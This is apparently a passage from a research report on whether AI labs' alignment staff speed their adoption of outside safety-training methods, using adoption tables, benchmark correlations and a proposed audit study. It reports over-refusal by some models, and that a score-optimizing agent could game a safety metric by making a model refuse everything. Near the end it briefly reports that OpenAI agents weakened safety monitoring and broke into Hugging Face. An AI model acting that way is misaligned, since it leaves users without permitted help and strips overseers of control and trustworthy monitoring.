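Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think most well-intentioned developers probably don't know they are releasing a less safe model. They did not survey developers, but their guess is plausible because a model can become less safe without scoring worse on the measure the fine-tuner cares about. When Seth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 medical consultations, its score on medical exam questions held steady, while its refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell by 29.5 percentage points from 87 percent.

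Fine-tuners can now run a safety test with free libraries and a few lines of code, but choosing the right test and interpreting the result still take knowledge. After medical training, Seth and colleagues' Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5 percent of one set of harmful prompts and 22.1 percent of another. A fine-tuner who had run only the first test would have seen little cause for concern. A fine-tuner who accepted Llama Guard's classification of the single-letter answers would have tried to fix a safety problem when the model had lost the ability to converse.

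The lending assistant shows another limit. Before fine-tuning, the model refused only 8.3 percent of the prompts that tried to draw it into unlawful discrimination, and 67 percent of its responses to them offered justifications based on traits such as sex or religion. After training on 1,035 loan decisions, it refused none of these prompts, and 96 percent of its responses contained such justifications, although its general refusal rate fell by only 4 points. Most of the problem therefore existed before fine-tuning, because the original developer had never prepared the model well for lending. Only someone who understood fair lending would have thought to test for this problem.

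*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist on which developers report whether they compared the modified model's safety with the original's and tested for losses in particular fields, such as medicine. Completing it requires no new alignment technique. For a fine-tuner, one person who knows to make that comparison may be more useful than several who could derive the DPO loss, because fixing the model can take as few as ten examples.

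## Comparing the cases: does adoption follow alignment staff?

In the documented cases, developers that do more alignment research did not generally adopt outside methods sooner. Google used Constitutional AI a year before DeepSeek did, but small teams at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute were the first to release well-known models trained with DPO. As a rough measure of alignment staff, the table's last column gives the Future of Life Institute's count of each company's safety publications from 2023 to May 2026.

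| Method and publication date | Adopter | Lag in months | Grade of adoption | Safety publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, May 2023 | Hugging Face (Zephyr) | 5 | Tested | Not covered |
| | Allen Institute (Tülu 2) | 6 | Tested | Not covered |
| | NVIDIA (Nemotron-4) | 13 | Modified, tested | Not covered |
| | Alibaba (Qwen2) | 14 or less | Used | 4 |
| | Meta (Llama 3) | 14 or less | Modified | 9 |
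| Constitutional AI, December 2022 | Google (Gemini 1.0) | 12 | Modified | 40 |
| | Hugging Face (Mistral demonstration) | 14 | Modified, tested | Not covered |
| | DeepSeek (V3) | 24 | Used | 0 |
| GRPO, February 2024 | Alibaba (Qwen2.5) | 10 | Used | 4 |
| | ByteDance and Tsinghua (DAPO) | 13 | Modified, tested | Not covered |
| Deliberative alignment, December 2024 | University-led teams (STAR-1, RealSafe-R1) | 4 | Modified, tested | Not covered |
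| | DeepSeek | Unknown | Unknown | 0 |
| Multi-teacher distillation, January 2026 | NVIDIA (Nemotron-Cascade 2, Nemotron 3 Ultra) | 2 | Modified, tested | Not covered |
| | DeepSeek (V4) | 3, if it was adoption | Modified | 0 |

The cases include no documented adoption of an outside method by Anthropic or OpenAI, which account for 74 of the 127 publications in the count. (OpenAI's rule-based rewards were probably a parallel invention.) We can therefore only compare Google, which has published a lot of safety research, with several companies that have published little or none.

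### Speed

Adoption lags are comparable only between developers adopting the same method, because some delays affected everyone. The first users of DPO had to wait for good preference data, and most developers ignored GRPO until R1's results showed what it could do.

Meta and Alibaba released models trained with DPO at about the same time, while Google used Constitutional AI a year before DeepSeek did. This is weak evidence for the theory, though it appears to fit the prediction of no gap for an easy method and a wide gap for a harder one. Neither Meta nor Alibaba had any safety publications in the 2023 count, so we would expect them to adopt DPO equally fast whether or not alignment staff matter. DeepSeek was also founded only in 2023, which explains part of its delay.

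GRPO and multi-teacher distillation were also hard to get working, but ByteDance, NVIDIA and DeepSeek each succeeded with one of them within about three months of a convincing demonstration. A lab with many alignment researchers might have been faster, but only by about three months at most.

### Quality

Adoption grades don't closely follow publication counts either. Google has by far the most safety publications of these adopters, but Hugging Face tested what Constitutional AI did to its model, while Google published no such test for Gemini. The highest grade depends partly on openness, which has little to do with the size of a safety staff.

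DeepSeek's treatment of two methods is more informative. Its engineers found that the usual form of multi-teacher distillation made training unstable, so they rebuilt it to compare probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Their account of Constitutional AI lists no principles and reports no effect on refusals. DeepSeek grew in the sixteen months between the two reports, but it was already very good at reinforcement learning by the first, so a general lack of engineering ability can't explain the contrast. Either it had too few people who knew about safety training, or it cared less about the result.

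### Publication counts and benchmark scores

We can also ask whether companies with more safety research release safer models. The index includes scores on HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark whose five tests cover jailbreaks, social bias, plainly harmful requests, hostile conversations and the balance between helpfulness and caution. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. Meta has no score, which leaves eight companies.

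Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Companies with equal values each get the average of the places they occupy. The four companies without publications take places 5 to 8, so each gets a rank of 6.5. Google DeepMind and xAI share places 4 and 5 on the benchmark, so each gets 4.5.

| Company | Publications | Rank | HELM Safety | Rank | Difference in rank |
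|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 0.96 | 3 | −2 |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | 2 | 0.87 | 4.5 | −2.5 |
| OpenAI | 28 | 3 | 0.97 | 2 | 1 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4 | 4 | 0.98 | 1 | 3 |
| xAI | 0 | 6.5 | 0.87 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 6.5 | 0.81 | 6 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 6.5 | 0.80 | 7 | −0.5 |
| Mistral | 0 | 6.5 | 0.67 | 8 | −1.5 |

The squared differences add up to 27. The shortcut formula found in most textbooks gives 1 − (6 × 27)/(8 × 63) = 0.68, but it assumes that there are no ties. With ties, we have to calculate the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks. The average rank is 4.5. The squared deviations from it add up to 37 for publications and 41.5 for benchmark scores, and the products of the two deviations add up to 25.75:

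ρ = 25.75 / √(37 × 41.5) = 0.66

This is a fairly strong positive correlation, but it depends on how we treat one of Google's scores. Google's average is 0.87 only if we leave out its score of 0.00 on the social bias test. That test requires an exact match to the expected answer, so the zero probably means the answers were in the wrong format. If we count the zero, Google's average falls to 0.70 and the correlation to 0.37. If we drop the bias test for all eight companies, which is fairer, the correlation is 0.48.

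The index also reports three other sets of safety benchmarks. The same calculation gives correlations of 0.58 for TrustLLM, 0.51 for the Center for AI Safety's collection and 0.20 for HELM AIR. All four are positive, but they are not independent evidence because they cover the same eight companies.

With so few companies, chance can produce a high correlation. For eight companies without ties, the correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Removing Mistral lowers the HELM Safety correlation from 0.66 to 0.56, and removing Alibaba raises it to 0.73. Including Meta's score would not have helped much, because nine companies is still a small sample.

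Comparing publication counts with the index's overall grades would be circular, because the Future of Life Institute includes technical safety research among the 37 indicators behind the grades, and the experts who assigned them could see the publication counts. That comparison would give a much clearer result, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both the highest grades and the most publications.

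Even a reliable correlation with benchmark scores would not show that companies had adopted outside methods. A company can score well with techniques it invented itself, or with a model that refuses too much if the benchmark only counts refusals. Z.ai had the best score on HELM AIR, which measures how often a model refuses requests that it should refuse. On XSTest, which also checks that a model answers harmless questions, it scored 0.46, while no other company scored below 0.75. Its model probably refuses many harmless requests, as R1 did after outside groups repaired it.

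### The rival explanations

Ease of learning explains much of the difference in adoption between methods such as DPO and the full form of Constitutional AI. But it can't explain why two developers treated the same method differently, unless one was better prepared for it.

The presence of general training staff best explains the spread of GRPO and distillation. It explains R1 less well, because R1's developers had the skills to make the model refuse more harmful requests but released it without doing so.

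Computing power affects which method a developer prefers, as when Meta chose DPO over PPO, but limited computing power doesn't prevent a developer from using safety methods that need as little of it as STAR-1.

The effects of hiring and personal contacts are harder to separate from the effect of alignment staff. Nathan Lambert took knowledge of DPO from Hugging Face to the Allen Institute, and DeepSeek may have hired an author of the distillation work it credited. Labs with many alignment researchers also have more contact with outside safety researchers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mentor outside safety researchers through the MATS training programme and fund outside research. The institute found no formal mentorship or grant programme for safety research at the other six companies. If these three companies do learn of outside methods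 sooner, their contacts may be the reason. However, a company needs alignment researchers to serve as mentors, so contacts may be one way alignment staff help.

A commercial motive fits both the contrast between DeepSeek's two adoptions and the history of R1. It is less convincing as an explanation for Hugging Face and the Allen Institute, which gave their models away and still put chat quality first. A wish to impress other researchers could have had the same effect.

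Regulation seems to affect some companies' ratings from the Future of Life Institute, which attributes those of Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek largely to China's regulatory environment. But these three companies work under the same national rules, and their HELM Safety scores range from 0.80 to 0.98. Mistral has the lowest score of all, though it is based in the European Union, which the institute calls a leader in AI safety regulation. National rules therefore can't explain most of the variation in how the models behave.

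Differences in disclosure could hide a real effect of alignment staff on adoption. Outsiders can date DeepSeek's adoptions but not Anthropic's, so they would mostly miss fast adoption by well-staffed labs.

### Do cautious labs adopt more?

Some advocates of AI regulation argue that without it, good outside safety research could leave a reckless lab in front, because labs would adopt the research unevenly. Safety measures take time and computing power, so labs with cautious leaders would slow down by adopting them voluntarily, letting reckless labs that ignore them pull ahead. On this view, the leading labs would then attract more investment and use their better models to speed up their own research, which would widen the gap.

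If the argument is right, a correlation between alignment staff and adoption would be misleading. Cautious leaders would both hire alignment researchers and adopt outside safety methods, so the two would be correlated even if the researchers contributed nothing to adoption.

Some of the evidence fits the first half of the argument, about who adopts. DeepSeek's R1-0528 update was still easy to jailbreak after three outside teams had published their fixes. But two unregulated decisions are evidence against it. NVIDIA and Xiaomi, neither known for being especially cautious, both trained separate safety specialists for their 2026 models.

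Another problem with the claim that cautious labs fall behind is that many alignment methods require few resources, as STAR-1 did, or improve the product, as RLHF did. The claim is stronger for long safety tests before release, which can delay a product by weeks. But the labs with the most safety research had not fallen behind by mid-2026, when the Future of Life Institute described Anthropic as having the strongest model. A defender of the claim could reply that falling behind takes time.

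Labs can also become less cautious under pressure. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, and that some of them cited their competitors. This supports the idea that competition makes it harder for labs to prioritize safety. It also means that a lab classed as cautious or reckless may not stay that way.

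### What firms learn at scientific conferences

None of the AI cases can show that research staff cause adoption, because companies that differ in staff differ in many other ways. Research on other firms has come closer. *Like Stars* (Baruffaldi and Poege, 2024) studied whether companies learn from the computer science conferences they take part in. Its data cover 6,846 conferences between 1996 and 2010 and 4,800 firms that presented papers at them or sponsored them.

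Firms go to conferences on subjects they already care about, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Baruffaldi and Poege compared papers from a conference where a firm took part with papers from similar conferences in the same year where it did not. They checked whether the firm cited each paper in a patent within five years.

They then used airline routes to get better evidence of causation. Researchers are more likely to present at a conference if they can fly there directly, and whether a direct flight exists has no obvious connection with whether a particular firm needs their results. If firms more often cite papers that were presented at their conferences thanks to direct flights, encountering the papers there probably led to the citations.

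Being at the same conference raised the chance of a patent citation by about 0.3 percentage points. That is small in absolute terms, but the average chance was only 0.17 percent. The effect depended heavily on how the firm took part:

| The firm's part in the conference | Effect on the chance of citation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 0.4 (not statistically significant) |
| One paper, no sponsorship | 0.0 |
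| Two to four papers, no sponsorship | 0.9 |
| Five or more papers, no sponsorship | 2.0 |
| Sponsor with at least one paper | 3.0 |

The effect was also larger for firms that employed more scientists and for firms whose own research resembled the paper. Both results agree with Cohen and Levinthal's theory. But even the 50 firms with the most scientists gained nothing measurable from conferences where they presented only one paper. A large staff was apparently not enough without active work in the field. This suggests that a few researchers who publish on alignment training would help an AI lab adopt alignment techniques more than a hundred researchers in other fields would.

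Baruffaldi and Poege also found that firms cited the authors' earlier papers more often and collaborated more with these researchers. Those papers were already public, so the firms must have gained something by meeting the authors that they had not gained by reading. The teams behind Zephyr and Tülu 2 had a similar advantage when they discussed DPO with its inventors.

The evidence from flights makes the basic effect of an encounter credible, but not the differences between firms, because companies chose how many papers to present and how many scientists to employ, and those choices may reflect an interest in the subject. Patent citations are also an indirect sign of use. The data end in 2010, long before researchers routinely released working code and model weights with their papers. That practice has probably made personal contact less important for methods as simple as DPO.

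### AI agents as a substitute for staff

A developer that lacks research staff can now hand some of the work to AI agents that write and run code. The best current figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how such agents speed up the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents completed these shares of research tasks without human help:

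| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned to agents, so better models may not account for all of the rise. Agents succeeded more often at monitoring training runs for problems (79 percent) than at writing the code that runs finished models (25 percent).

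Tasks like these make up a large part of adopting a published method, since someone has to get the code running, watch the training and find out why it fails. Agents should therefore help most with the work that general training staff do. A pilot experiment suggests the same. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the AI evaluator METR randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, got as far in about 4.4 hours as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

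If everyone gets the same help, the gap between large and small developers may barely change. In the earlier example of a hard method, a small firm absorbed 2.5 of 10 units of outside knowledge and a large firm 7.5. If agents make each firm's research 1.8 times as effective for learning, the small firm absorbs 3.8 units and the large firm 8.4. The small firm gains more in relative terms, but the difference only shrinks from 5.0 to 4.7. (The factor of 1.8 is borrowed from a comparison of two AI models on one task, so this is an illustration and not a forecast.)

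Large developers can also afford more help from AI agents. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. A hobbyist could not pay that for long, though reproducing one method takes far less than a year of agent use at that rate.

In answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing power, to keep the agents. These researchers apparently see agents as a substitute for many colleagues. They were not asked which colleagues agents could replace, and the answer may differ for alignment work. METR's task had a clear measure of success, the running time of a script, but an agent that tries to reduce harmful answers can reach a perfect score by making the model refuse everything, and someone has to notice that this is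 the wrong result. Agents themselves also need supervision. EconoTimes notes that two of OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring.

OpenAI put more people on safety as its agents improved. By its own count, the workweeks it spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September, the largest absolute rise of any research area it tracks. OpenAI links the rise to new hires, transfers from other teams and the aftermath of a July incident in which its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

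### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would need internal records, because public reports omit too many adoptions and nearly all failed attempts. Developers could give these records to an outside auditor who publishes only combined results. A workable design would have four parts:

1. **Sample.** About 40 developers and 12 methods published between 2023 and 2025, which gives 480 pairs. Half of the methods should mainly make models safer and half mainly make them more useful. Engineers who know nothing about who adopted what would rate each method's difficulty by trying to reproduce it.
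2. **Dates.** For each pair, the auditor records when the developer first tried the method, when it had a working version and when it released a model trained with it. Tracking would continue until the end of 2027, and methods that a developer tried and rejected would count as tried.
3. **Staff.** The measure is the number of full-time workers on alignment training in the quarter before a method's publication, so that people hired to adopt the method don't count. General training staff, computing power and recent hires from the inventors' organisation need separate figures. OpenAI's tally of workweeks shows that a company can collect such data.
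4. **Comparison.** The main question is whether alignment staff shorten the time for hard safety methods by more than they do for easy methods or for hard methods that mainly improve usefulness. Comparing methods within each developer removes the advantages that a rich or well-run company has with every method.

The date of the first attempt is essential for separating skill from motive. A developer that doesn't care about a method will start late or never. Once it has started, the time it needs to get a working version depends more on what its staff can do. The invented figures below show a result that would favour the alignment-staff prediction:

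| Median months from first attempt to working version | Few alignment staff | Many alignment staff |
|---|---|---|
| Easy methods | 1 | 1 |
| Hard methods that mainly improve usefulness | 4 | 4 |
| Hard safety methods | 9 | 4 |

If the last row also showed 4 and 4, and developers with few alignment staff only started later, motive would be the better explanation. General training staff would be the better explanation if the times in both hard rows fell as that staff grew, with no further effect from alignment staff.

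Measuring speed alone would let a developer look fast by releasing a model that refuses everything. The auditor would therefore also test each working version on the same harmful and harmless prompts, before and after the developer applied the method.

Records can't rule out every hidden difference between companies, but an experiment like METR's could. Researchers could recruit 30 pairs of training engineers and 30 mixed pairs, each with one training engineer and one alignment researcher. Each pair would get the same open-weight model, chips and AI agents, and would have two weeks to reproduce a method from its paper. A coin toss would decide whether the pair worked on deliberative alignment or on GRPO. Because everyone would have the same instructions and pay, differences in motive should mostly disappear. If alignment researchers matter for the reason Cohen and Levinthal gave, the mixed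 pairs should do better at deliberative alignment, especially at keeping the model willing to answer harmless questions, and no better at GRPO.
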